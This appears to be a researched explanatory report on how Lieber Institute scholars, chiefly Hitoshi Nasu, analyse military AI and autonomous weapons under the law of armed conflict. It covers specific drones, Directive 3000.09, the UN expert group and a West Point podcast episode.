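# Lieber Institute scholars on military AI, in podcasts and on the Articles of War blog

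## What the Lieber Institute publishes, and whether it has a podcast

The Lieber Institute for Law & Warfare is a research center at the United States Military Academy at West Point. It studies the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or the law of war, which governs how wars may be fought. The institute holds workshops, edits a book series and publishes a blog, Articles of War. Searches in early December 2026 found no podcast produced by the institute, but its scholars have discussed military AI as guests on other podcasts.

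### The search for a podcast

On March 30, 2026, the menu on Articles of War's *Editorial Board* page listed events, the blog, books, research and education, but no podcast. The Lieber Institute's homepage, *At the crossroads of scholarship and practice*, mentioned research, publications, events and education on November 24, but no podcast. West Point's page about the institute, *Lieber Institute for Law & Warfare*, doesn't mention one either.

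West Point Press' *Podcasts* lists shows from the Academy's departments and research centers. In November 2025 it had six entries, none of them from the Lieber Institute. Inside West Point is the dean's show; the Irregular Warfare Podcast, the Urban Warfare Project and the MWI Podcast come from the Modern War Institute, a separate research center at West Point; and the Academy's social scientists make The SOSH Podcast and Social Science of War. That copy of the list is a year old and no longer complete, since the Modern War Institute started a seventh show in June 2026 with *Introducing the MWI Book Club* (2026). A Lieber Institute podcast could in principle also have started since November 2025.

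Four web searches and a news search in December found no Lieber Institute podcast. They covered podcast directories only through a general web index, so they might have missed a short-lived or badly labeled show. If the institute promoted a regular series, its homepage would probably mention it.

### The institute and its blog

The institute dates from 2016, according to the blog's launch post, Articles of War (2020). When the post appeared, the institute was called the Lieber Institute for Law & *Land* Warfare, and versions of that name still appear in podcast notes.

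The Lieber Institute is named after Francis Lieber, the professor who drafted most of General Orders No. 100 for the Union army in 1863. The order, now known as the Lieber Code, protected civilians and required soldiers to treat captured enemies humanely, whatever their race. It also covered military necessity and permitted methods of fighting. Although the code bound only the Union army in the American Civil War, other countries endorsed it or based their own codes on it, and the Lieber Institute traces the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Conventions back to it. West Point began teaching the code in 1863. Lieber's son, Guido Norman Lieber, became West Point's second Professor of Law in 1878 and later the Army's chief lawyer.

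In its mission statement, the institute describes a "troubling lack of unanimity" among states over what the law of armed conflict requires. It holds that the law works only while its rules stay definite and the people bound by them understand and accept them. This helps explain its interest in new technology, where lawyers have the least settled practice to rely on.

The Lieber Institute's longer work appears in the Lieber Studies, a series from Oxford University Press. Each autumn, invited scholars discuss their research at West Point, and their papers become a new volume, according to the institute's *Events*. Ronald Alcala, then a lieutenant colonel teaching law at the Academy, and Eric Talbot Jensen edited the second volume, *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Law of Armed Conflict*. More recently, the institute has addressed AI directly through a workshop on its use in multinational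 operations, blog series, and a manual on the law of AI in warfare.

Articles of War opened on August 5, 2020. It is named after the regulations that the Continental Congress adopted for its army in 1775. West Point cadets studied a later version of those regulations in the 1820s. The founding editors planned about one post a week, on subjects from targeting and detention to occupation and weapons law. The blog is meant to bring "operational perspectives" into legal debate, and serving military lawyers write for it as well as academics. By March 2026 Colonel Joshua Berry and Professor Sean Watts were its editors-in-chief and Liisi Adamson was its managing editor. Alcala, by then a colonel, was an executive editor with Professor Jennifer Maddocks. The other editors included Robert Lawless and Hitoshi Nasu, who have both appeared on podcasts about the future of war.

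The blog carries a disclaimer that posts express their authors' views, which may differ from those of the Academy, the Army or the Defense Department. The editors say they do not screen articles to fit an agenda. So if a West Point professor argues in a post that an autonomous drone is lawful, that is a specialist's opinion, not evidence of what the Army has decided.

### Shows a listener might mistake for the institute's

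Inside West Point is probably the podcast easiest to confuse with a Lieber Institute show. Swain (2023) announced it that March in *West Point Dean Launches New Podcast*. Its host, Brigadier General Shane Reeves, is the Academy's dean and interviews West Point scholars about their research. Nasu was one of two guests on an August 2023 episode, *Artificial Intelligence on the Modern Battlefield* (2023).

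The Modern War Institute, which shares the campus, covered the topic early on its main podcast. Its 2019 episode *Autonomous Weapons and the Next War* featured Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, a book on such weapons. The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School, which trains the Army's lawyers, produces *NSL Unscripted*, a show for practitioners of national security law. The Army War College's podcast, War Room, has an episode called *War Crimes and Accountability* that introduces the law of armed conflict.

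Two of the most likely candidates have no tie to the US Army. Craig Martin, a law professor, hosts JIB/JAB: The Laws of War Podcast, whose title plays on *jus in bello* (the law on conduct in war) and *jus ad bellum* (the law on going to war). According to Martin, in *Podcasts*, it began in the summer of 2020, the same season as Articles of War, and has had more than 48 episodes. Lauren Sanders interviews specialists on the Australian podcast Law and the Future of War, where Nasu discussed AI in targeting in 2022.

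Other appearances by the institute's people were mainly about subjects other than military AI. Lawless, its research director, spoke on Law and the Future of War about biological weapons and about battlefields where sensors leave little hidden. (The episode's notes misspell the institute's name as "Leiber", so a simple text search for "Lieber" will miss it.) He and Reeves also discussed one of their articles on Lawfare's *Shane Reeves and Rob Lawless on Data-Rich Battlefields and the Future LOAC*, which covered how armies exploit data, how they deceive each other's sensors, and how both strain the law. Watts gave the last of three introductory episodes on the law of war for the NAWL Podcast, a show from a women lawyers' association.

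### The law of a single strike

Nearly everything these scholars say about AI relies on a few legal concepts, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck loaded with rockets, parked beside a bakery in a contested town, and a commander wants to destroy the truck.

*Distinction* is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The truck is a military objective because it contributes to the enemy's fighting and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. The commander may not target the bakery or its customers. If the truck is carrying flour, the commander may not target it either, so the first problem is to find out what it is carrying.

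Civilians may still die when a commander obeys that rule. The commander may aim at the truck and expect the blast to reach people in the bakery. *Proportionality* forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. No formula converts one into the other. An attack expected to kill two civilians might be lawful if the rockets are about to hit a crowded base, and plainly unlawful if the truck has broken down and threatens nobody. Lawyers judge the decision by what the commander could reasonably have known beforehand, rather than by how many people turned out to be inside. Bad information can therefore lead a commander acting in good faith to a terrible result, so the software that supplies the information matters too.

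*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and spare civilians. Here the commander could send the drone round for a second look, wait until the bakery closes, or pick a smaller warhead. The commander may also have to warn civilians if circumstances permit. If a school bus pulls up, the commander must call off or delay the strike. What is feasible depends on the situation, so an army with an hour to spare and three drones overhead must do more than a platoon under fire.

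The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains the fullest written version of all three rules. The United States never ratified it but accepts the core of these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

A *weapons legal review* happens much earlier, before any commander has the missile to fire. A state's lawyers check whether a new weapon can be used lawfully: whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether a crew can direct it at a specific target. In 2021, Michael Meier, the US Army's law-of-war specialist, reviewed every new weapon proposed for the service, according to *The Policy and Law of Lethal Autonomy* (2021), an episode of The Convergence, another Army podcast. AI makes the task harder because engineers may retrain a target-recognition program a month after it passes review, unlike an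 artillery shell, which stays the same.

### Adviser or weapon

In one version of the strike with AI, software compares the drone's video with earlier images of rocket trucks, marks this truck on a screen and ranks it above other possible targets. An officer studies the picture and decides to strike, and a crew fires. The software is an *AI decision-support system*, which analyzes data and offers advice to people who then decide.

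In another version, the crew launches a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that can circle while it searches. It is programmed to attack rocket trucks inside a ten-kilometer square during the next hour. It finds the truck and dives without anyone approving the strike. This is an *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise defines these weapons by their capacity to select targets and apply force.

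The recognition software could be identical in both cases, but the human judgment happens at different times. The officer at the screen can weigh the value of hitting a particular truck against the harm to a particular bakery when deciding whether to strike, while the commander who launches the munition has to judge in advance for every truck it might encounter in that square and that hour, including any parked next to bakeries. The legal duty stays with people either way. "The commander remains accountable," Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

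Having a person at the screen does not guarantee careful judgment, because an officer may approve whatever the software marks without really deciding. After talking to the defense scholar Michael Horowitz, Schneider said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the real danger was less killer drones than generals who trust their dashboards too much.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which picks targets and commands drones should be called an autonomous weapon as much as the drones themselves. In the example, the program would go from adviser to weapon once it assigned the truck to a drone and ordered the attack without an officer confirming it. This is a good point, because the usual definition depends on what a system does, regardless of whether it flies. But CSIS also includes any military software agent whose actions can lead to a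 kill. Read literally, that would cover the program that merely marked the truck for the officer, which would remove the distinction between adviser and weapon.

### Directive 3000.09

The definition that CSIS wants to widen comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. It assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons and sets guidelines to make failures rarer and less harmful.

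The directive does not ban autonomous weapon systems. It mainly requires that they be designed so commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve certain systems before development and again before fielding. Because the directive is internal policy, it is fairly easy to change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and a search in December found no report of a new version. How far the update should go is disputed. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* agrees with CSIS that the terms are causing trouble, because people use "autonomous weapons" for different things, but recommends tightening the existing definitions.

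### The UN expert group

The international counterpart is slower. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Meetings under the convention first discussed these weapons in 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *Alternative Processes for Negotiating a Killer Robots Treaty* (2022). Decisions need consensus, so any member can veto them.

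The group's latest three-year mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement. One draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would have had states keep these weapons within a responsible chain of human command. It also recommended understandable controls and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. The final report followed on September 5, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but was watered down at the insistence of Russia and the United States, among others. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so "watered down" is a partisan description, but it lists specific deletions: design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability,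 explainability and traceability.

By then 76 states wanted to negotiate binding rules. On November 21, after a week in which Russia blocked formal negotiations and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, the members compromised. They will "elaborate" an instrument that may or may not be binding, and the experts will report back in 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

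*How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, a post on the institute's blog whose opening appeared on the Lieber Institute homepage, concedes that the September report does little more than repeat existing law but defends its value. NPR was more critical, concluding that the weapons will stay "unregulated" for at least two more years. That is true only in the sense that they will have no rules written specially for them. A commander who sends a loitering munition after the rocket truck is already bound by the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

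## Hitoshi Nasu on AI in targeting and on autonomous drones

Hitoshi Nasu also starts from the view that existing law covers loitering munitions. He is a professor of law at West Point, a senior faculty fellow of the Lieber Institute, and a member of the Academy's Robotic Research Center. Between 2021 and 2023 he wrote three posts for Articles of War about particular drones, and he gave a podcast interview on the same subject in 2022. He is fairly hopeful about military AI, which he thinks can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians as long as commanders restrict where and how they use it.

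### The 2022 interview

Lauren Sanders interviewed Nasu for *AI and its role in facilitating targeting operations*, a 24-minute episode of Law and the Future of War released on May 18, 2022. Searches in December 2026 found no transcript, so this account relies on the show notes.

The producers call AI in targeting "a well traversed topic", but say people seldom focus on its benefits. Nasu talked about how the technology can help people make decisions during military operations. He also discussed the UN expert group on autonomous weapons and what regulation could realistically achieve. The notes don't include his answer, but he had already written that he doubted a treaty banning the weapons would work, and in 2023 he proposed an alternative.

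The notes refer listeners to his posts on two drones, the Kargu-2 and the Hunter 2-S. The second, Articles of War's *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (2022), appeared seven weeks before the episode and briefly makes the case for AI as an aid. Nasu describes target selection as a human process that relies on intelligence. Staff work out what the mission needs, study the enemy's systems and surroundings, and pass their results to a commander. AI can make the collection and analysis faster and more accurate, which gives the commander, who still decides, better information. Nasu thought Israel's operation in Gaza in May 2021 had proved these gains in speed and accuracy.

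### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. It flies at its target and detonates an explosive charge close by. An operator can control it, or its onboard software can steer it and classify what the camera sees. Nasu treats it as a weapon against people, though STM also advertises it for use against vehicles.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of the arms embargo, made the drone famous. The panel described an offensive that the UN-backed government in Tripoli announced in March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. It wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

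Several publications took this to mean that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time, but the panel had not written that. The panel's "or" leaves open which machines hit whom, and a drone that can work without a link may still have had one. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a casebook entry by Rešlová, reprints a Verge article in which James Vincent put the question to specialists. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that machine learning played a part in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London wasn't sure that anyone had used the autonomous mode, and he pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use.

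It is also uncertain whether these weapons caused casualties among Haftar's forces. Vincent read the panel's phrase "suffered significant casualties" that way, but it probably refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defense systems. The phrase comes straight after a mention of the Pantsirs, and the rest of the sentence is about running them in a passive mode to avoid jamming.

In Articles of War's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Nasu, then still at the University of Exeter, called the argument over the first robot killing misguided. He thought it mattered more whether the drone could operate within the law of armed conflict and whether its users had employed it lawfully. He didn't claim to know what had happened in Libya, but his analysis can be applied to a Kargu-2 sent after a retreating column with no data link to its operator.

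Distinction is the main difficulty. Software may recognize soldiers by their uniforms if it was trained to, but this was a civil war, and members of armed groups often wear ordinary clothes. Civilians who join the fighting are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in it. A sensor that detects weapons would help, but it could mistake a farmer carrying a rifle to defend his land for a fighter.

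Nasu would avoid most of the problem by having commanders release the drone only where they expect no civilians, after taking every feasible precaution to make sure of it. The software would then not have to tell fighters from civilians. This seems right as law, but the condition is hard to meet, because most Libyans live near the coast, where the offensive took place, and a retreating column can move into a town.

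Even a battlefield without civilians may have fighters who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. The law forbids attacking them but doesn't protect fighters who are only retreating, so the drone would have to tell them apart. Nasu doubts that image processing can reliably detect an unconscious fighter or an internal injury. It might detect a fighter dropping his rifle, but some fighters can't let go of theirs. He concludes that a commander who knowingly uses a drone that cannot spare fighters who are *hors de combat* may in effect be ordering that no quarter be given, which is illegal. This is a more serious obstacle for weapons that target people than the rest of his post suggests, because fighters can surrender even where there are no civilians.

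Nasu gives proportionality less attention. Because the charge is small and explodes near its target, he considered the rule relevant only if someone used the drone in a *heavily* populated area. That is too lenient, since one family in a car beside the convoy would be enough to make the rule relevant. His later post on the Hunter 2-S uses a better test, under which proportionality matters wherever civilian casualties are possible.

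Precautions before launch include checking that the column is military and limiting where and how long the drone may search. After launch, an operator without a link can't see that a target has turned out to be civilian or call off the strike, so only the software could cancel it. The panel's account of the offensive doesn't cover what the commanders checked, what limits they set or whether the drones could abort, so readers can't tell from it whether the attacks were lawful.

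Nasu concludes that the law already prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot meet these requirements, and that nobody has to approve each strike if the commander has set suitable limits. He sees no accountability gap, because commanders are always responsible for the weapons they use. Marta Bo disagrees in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), which concerns mistakes in targeting. They disagree partly about what accountability means. A commander can be responsible for a strike without having committed a crime, since war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. There may be no one to prosecute if the software makes an error that nobody foresaw.

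In August 2021, two months after Nasu's post, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, in a statement that Rešlová also reprints. It wanted to ban those that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the others, for instance to places without civilians. That restriction is close to Nasu's solution, but he and the ICRC disagree about weapons aimed at people. The ICRC would rule out an autonomous Kargu-2 attack on fighters however well the software worked, whereas Nasu's view of such an attack depends on the software's performance and the commander's precautions.

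### The Hunter 2-S swarm

The Hunter 2-S is an easier case. Halcon, a defense company in the United Arab Emirates, unveiled the 1.25-meter-long fixed-wing drone, which flies in a swarm, in February 2022. According to Halcon's chief executive, the drones communicate after identifying a target and decide among themselves how many should dive at it. Nasu judged from the limited public information that the Hunter 2-S was a weapon against aircraft and armored vehicles, and that a human operator would choose the target or group of targets.

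He saw little in the law on weapons themselves that would prohibit it. It isn't inherently indiscriminate if it is accurate and reliable enough, and the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering applies to those meant to injure people.

Distinction is harder, because an object's appearance doesn't determine its status. An ordinary car becomes a military objective if a driver is using it to carry a bomb to a checkpoint, but a camera may show only a car. Nasu would therefore have people choose the targets and the software find them. The swarm would take over only part of "weaponeering", the calculation of what it takes to destroy a given target.

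He also distinguishes human error from software error. If an analyst wrongly labels a civilian building as a command post and the swarm correctly tracks that building, the use of an autonomous system doesn't in itself violate distinction. If the recognition software causes the mix-up, the commander's knowledge matters, because using a system despite a known and intolerable risk of misidentification would make the attack indiscriminate.

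The post also discusses precautions. The crew guiding a laser-guided bomb can sometimes "shift cold", steering it away from the target after release, but the bomb still lands somewhere. A loitering drone could return to circling, so in the earlier example of the rocket truck, it could break off its dive when the school bus arrived. The law doesn't forbid weapons that lack this ability where aborting isn't feasible. But Nasu suggests that commanders may have to consider it once the technology is viable, which could raise the legal standard for people using drones.

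Nasu called the ethical case for the Hunter 2-S strong, since the drone could destroy a target with fewer rounds, and stronger still if it could catch human errors such as wrong coordinates. But he was describing what such a drone might do, and he didn't have evidence that the Hunter 2-S could abort an attack or notice passers-by.

### Nova 2, Legion-X and the political declaration

By November 2023 Israel was fighting in Gaza again. Nasu's Articles of War post *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration* (2023) discusses two systems available to Israel. Nova 2, from the American company Shield AI, is a small drone that maps tunnels and buildings without GPS, communications or a pilot. Legion-X, from Israel's Elbit Systems, controls several drones at once, and the drones can carry grenade-sized explosive charges.

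His legal question came from a US-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 46 states had endorsed by that month. Under its Point J, states should build in safeguards, such as a way to deactivate a system that shows "unintended behavior". Nasu asked what should trigger the shutdown. A timer might run out too early, or long after the weapon had begun to fail. Stopping whenever the operator loses contact would remove a main advantage of these drones, their ability to keep working when communications fail. Engineers would also find "unintended behavior" hard to measure.

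He preferred to base the trigger on the consequences of failure. States could plausibly argue that an armed Legion-X drone should stop after even a slight loss of its ability to tell fighters from civilians, while a Nova 2 that starts bumping into obstacles can carry on. Engineers would need agreed metrics for this, which Nasu expected them to develop sooner or later.

Nasu also thought that Point J might become law, even though the declaration isn't a treaty. The International Court of Justice held that France's public statements bound it to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. Alternatively, if many states built in the same safeguards, the practice could become customary law, which would bind China, Iran and Russia too unless they objected.

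The French comparison looks weak. A declaration binds a state only if the state clearly intends it to, and this one uses "should" throughout and was not meant to create new obligations. The safeguards could more plausibly become binding through custom, but that would be slow, because states would have to install them out of a sense of legal duty. Since the UN expert group's final report left out predictability and reliability, a common standard still seems some way off. His prediction that a treaty was unlikely has held so far.

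The post also contains Nasu's fullest answer on regulation. He called human control a "hollow notion" because diplomats can interpret it in many ways and it gives engineers little guidance. He favored "systems of control", an idea that Australia put forward in 2019. It covers the whole life of a weapon, including how developers manage data, assess risks and test the product before an armed force buys it. This approach is more useful to engineers, but it depends heavily on the institutions that do the testing and checking.

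### The record since then

Nasu cited Gaza in 2021 as proof that AI made intelligence work faster and more accurate. The far longer war that began there in 2023 provides much more evidence for judging his optimism. After it began, the British defense think tank RUSI concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that Israel's AI tools had been more about speed than accuracy.

IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, explains how the same software can serve either purpose. AI could give analysts much more rigorous pictures of potential targets, but the military decides how sure it has to be before it treats someone or something as identified. Suppose that 1,000 trucks pass through a town in a day and 50 of them carry rockets. On a strict setting, the software might mark 35 of the rocket trucks and 2 others. On a loose setting it might mark 48 rocket trucks and 95 others,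 so that two-thirds of its suggestions are wrong. An officer on an eight-hour shift could spend about 13 minutes on each suggestion in the first case, but little more than 3 in the second. (These numbers are invented. Israel hasn't opened its systems to outside inspection, so the real ones are unknown.)

American forces have since adopted such tools widely. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the Maven Smart System in a video that ABC 17 News described in May 2026. Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for commanders, a job that used to take eight or nine separate systems. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, says the Pentagon reportedly used AI in the 2026 war with Iran to propose hundreds of targets, rank them and assess whether striking them was legal. Assessing legality goes well beyond the intelligence work Nasu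 had in mind.

On February 28, 2026, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls. Just Security noted that it was unclear how much AI had contributed. A Lawfare article argued that AI was the wrong thing to blame, because the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was deeply flawed with or without it. The link to AI is clearer in an earlier case. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* recounts how The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials have acknowledged AI-assisted targeting, though that doesn't establish that the software caused the mistake.

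The Lawfare argument partly supports Nasu, who always put the responsibility on people and procedures. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026, as KTVZ reported. But if procedures are what protect civilians, it matters a great deal that the Pentagon has weakened these "systems of control" while the number of suggested targets grows. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons and its work on assessing risks to civilians.

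AI could still do what Nasu hoped. The same tools that find rocket trucks could look for schools and bakeries, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* considers how they might help the staff who vet targets. But an analysis in Just Security found that military investment goes disproportionately to speed and lethality, while AI for legal compliance and civilian protection remains underfunded.

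Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington on September 16 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. On November 2, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) proposed in *Questions for Congress* what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Nasu's argument depends on this kind of information, because a commander can't weigh the risk of misidentification without knowing the error rate, and outsiders can't judge the commander without knowing what the software showed and how long anyone looked at it.

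Congress is also considering a House proposal that would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that helps select targets and plan strikes, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive was written for weapons, so it largely doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

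## The West Point dean's podcast episode on autonomous weapons

Nasu made a broader case for military AI on Inside West Point, in a 42-minute episode released on August 7, 2023. The dean, Shane Reeves, hosts the show. It isn't a Lieber Institute podcast, but Reeves is a military lawyer who wrote for Articles of War in its early days. His other guest was Colonel Christopher Korpela, a roboticist who directed West Point's Robotics Research Center and had testified for the United States before the UN expert group. None of the three opposes autonomous weapon systems, but Reeves raises some of the opponents' objections.

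The published transcript is machine-generated and unreliable in places. It writes "Lieber" as "Libra", and "centrifuge munitions" is almost certainly an error for "sensor-fuzed munitions", which scan for a target as they descend.

### An old recording and a revised directive

The conversation was out of date when the episode came out. Reeves and his guests probably recorded it in the second half of 2022, because Korpela mentions "where we thought we'd be in 2022" and expects an updated Directive 3000.09 "shortly", and Reeves had read an article by his guests that seems to date from about June 2022. The Pentagon was weighing an update that year, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, and issued it in January 2023. Korpela had retired by September 2023, when Sanjuan (2023), in *New Podcast*, promoted the episode on West Point's website.

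Korpela thought the new version would help define lethal autonomous weapons and separate autonomy from AI. But Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities, told reporters it was "not a major policy change". The new version clarified who was responsible for what, created a senior working group and took account of advances in AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explained that a weapon still counted as semi-autonomous if it could engage only targets that an operator had selected. Homing missiles that lock on after launch are an example.

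The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before fielding. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval, and a slightly different group of three gives the second. If engineers later make substantial changes to the system's algorithms or intended targets, it must go through the whole process again. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship by shooting down incoming missiles.

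The directive also requires tests against realistic enemy countermeasures. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. The written rules are demanding, but outsiders can't tell how they work in practice. The department has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

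The rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could change more. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption, but also for rigorous testing and accountable commanders. Some senators want to rely less on Pentagon policy. A Senate panel has backed making human judgment over autonomous weapons a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

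### Autonomy without AI

Reeves asked Korpela to explain the difference between autonomy and AI, two terms that people often confuse. Korpela described autonomy as the ability to operate without further human input, as when a robot enters a room, maps it and works out its own position. He described AI as a machine's imitation of human intelligence. In his work, it usually means a neural network that labels images. Such a network might tell an apple from an orange, but it might also mistake a dog for a cat if someone has tampered with the picture.

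A machine can have autonomy or AI without having both. Since around 1980, the US Navy's Phalanx guns have been able to track and shoot at incoming missiles on their own, using radar and fixed rules. The program that marks a rocket truck on an officer's screen uses AI but can't attack anything. A treaty on "AI weapons" might therefore exclude the guns and cover the program. The revised directive avoids this by covering autonomous weapons whether or not they use AI, and adding ethical principles for those that do. An official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) also said that not all autonomous weapons would use AI.

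Korpela's best example of useful automation is "auto adjust fire", which is not an autonomous weapon. His center was working on it with the Army's AI integration center in Pittsburgh. Normally a soldier called a forward observer watches where artillery shells land and radios corrections to the gun crew. In the project, a small drone does this instead. If a shell aimed at the rocket truck lands 80 meters to the left, the drone detects the impact and sends the correction, and the crew adjusts its aim. People have already chosen the target, so the software only has to measure the miss, and it can't help if a commander has picked the wrong truck. Korpela expected it to measure misses faster and more accurately than a person, which should mean fewer stray shells.

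### Whether bans can work

Much of the interview concerns *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, an article that Nasu and Korpela wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations' website. They argue that a treaty would be either redundant or harmful. They write that the law already forbids weapons that behave unpredictably, and that it is a war crime to use a weapon knowing that it can't reliably be directed at military targets. A ban that went further than existing law would not bind the states that invest most in the technology. States that did join would give up a possibly decisive weapon and the kind of humanitarian benefits that Nasu had seen in the Hunter 2-S.

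This leaves out most proposed treaties, which would go further than restating the law but stop short of a complete ban. Restating the law would place no new burden on law-abiding states, while a complete ban would place a heavy one on them. Existing law also sets no threshold for how reliable a weapon must be, so two governments could accept everything in the article and still disagree about a weapon that misidentifies one truck in fifty.

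Reeves, who acknowledged that he might be wrong, also argued from history. He said that popes and diplomats had tried to ban crossbows, bombing from balloons and military aircraft, and that every attempt failed because technology "always finds" its way into battle.

Of the three examples, only the crossbow ban was clearly in force when armies ignored it. In 1139 a church council under Pope Innocent II condemned the use of crossbows, and of ordinary bows, against Christians, but soldiers kept using both. The Hague declaration of 1899, which Reeves calls a complete prohibition on aerial warfare, only stopped its parties from dropping projectiles and explosives from the air, and only for five years. The American delegate William Crozier had argued for the time limit because later aircraft might hit their targets accurately and shorten wars, which is close to what Nasu says about drones. Germany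 and France stayed out when other states renewed the declaration in 1907, so it had no force in the First World War. Between the wars, diplomats discussed abolishing bombers but never agreed.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since drawn on the same period of history. In September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start operating by October 2027. Brandi Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project to build it is called Agincourt, after the battle that English longbowmen won in 1415. Hegseth's lesson was that cheap new weapons can beat expensive old ones. (France won the war, as Vincent points out.)

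Other bans have largely held. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, under the same convention that now hosts the UN expert group. Both the United States and China had been developing such weapons, but no army openly fields one today. Chemical weapons are a harder test, since armies had used them on a huge scale in the First World War. Syria's government broke the ban and killed many people with sarin, but the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, a month before Reeves's episode came out. The treaty against anti-personnel landmines supports Reeves more, because five European states announced in 2025 that they were leaving it out of fear of Russia, which had never joined.

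Bans seem to last when armies can do without the weapon and inspectors or rivals can recognize it. Armies could easily do without blinding lasers, and the treaty let them keep their laser rangefinders. Autonomy is much more useful, and it is hard to verify from outside because it may be only a software setting. So Reeves is probably right that a complete ban would fail. But his aircraft example also shows that states can regulate the use of a weapon they haven't banned. They never banned the bomber, yet the First Additional Protocol forbids its parties to bomb a whole town as if the separate military targets in it were a single target.

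Reeves then asked why the debate mattered if bans were bound to fail. Nasu answered that a democracy needs public support, especially from engineers, whom he hoped to win over. He complained about Microsoft employees who had protested against supplying the Army with augmented-reality goggles. His answer partly undercuts the claim that campaigns are futile, since a campaign that persuades engineers can slow a weapon's development without a treaty. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's response unprecedented coercion.

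### The comparison with drones

Nasu cited a more recent precedent, the debate over drones. A decade earlier, he said, critics had warned that drone crews would kill recklessly because they wouldn't feel what a soldier feels when facing an enemy. Research had since found that crews do react emotionally, and now "no one questions the legality of using drones". He thought that fears of robots running out of control were the same kind of speculation. In *'Killer robots' are a reality in future battlefields*, he had already warned against "wild speculation" inspired by Hollywood.

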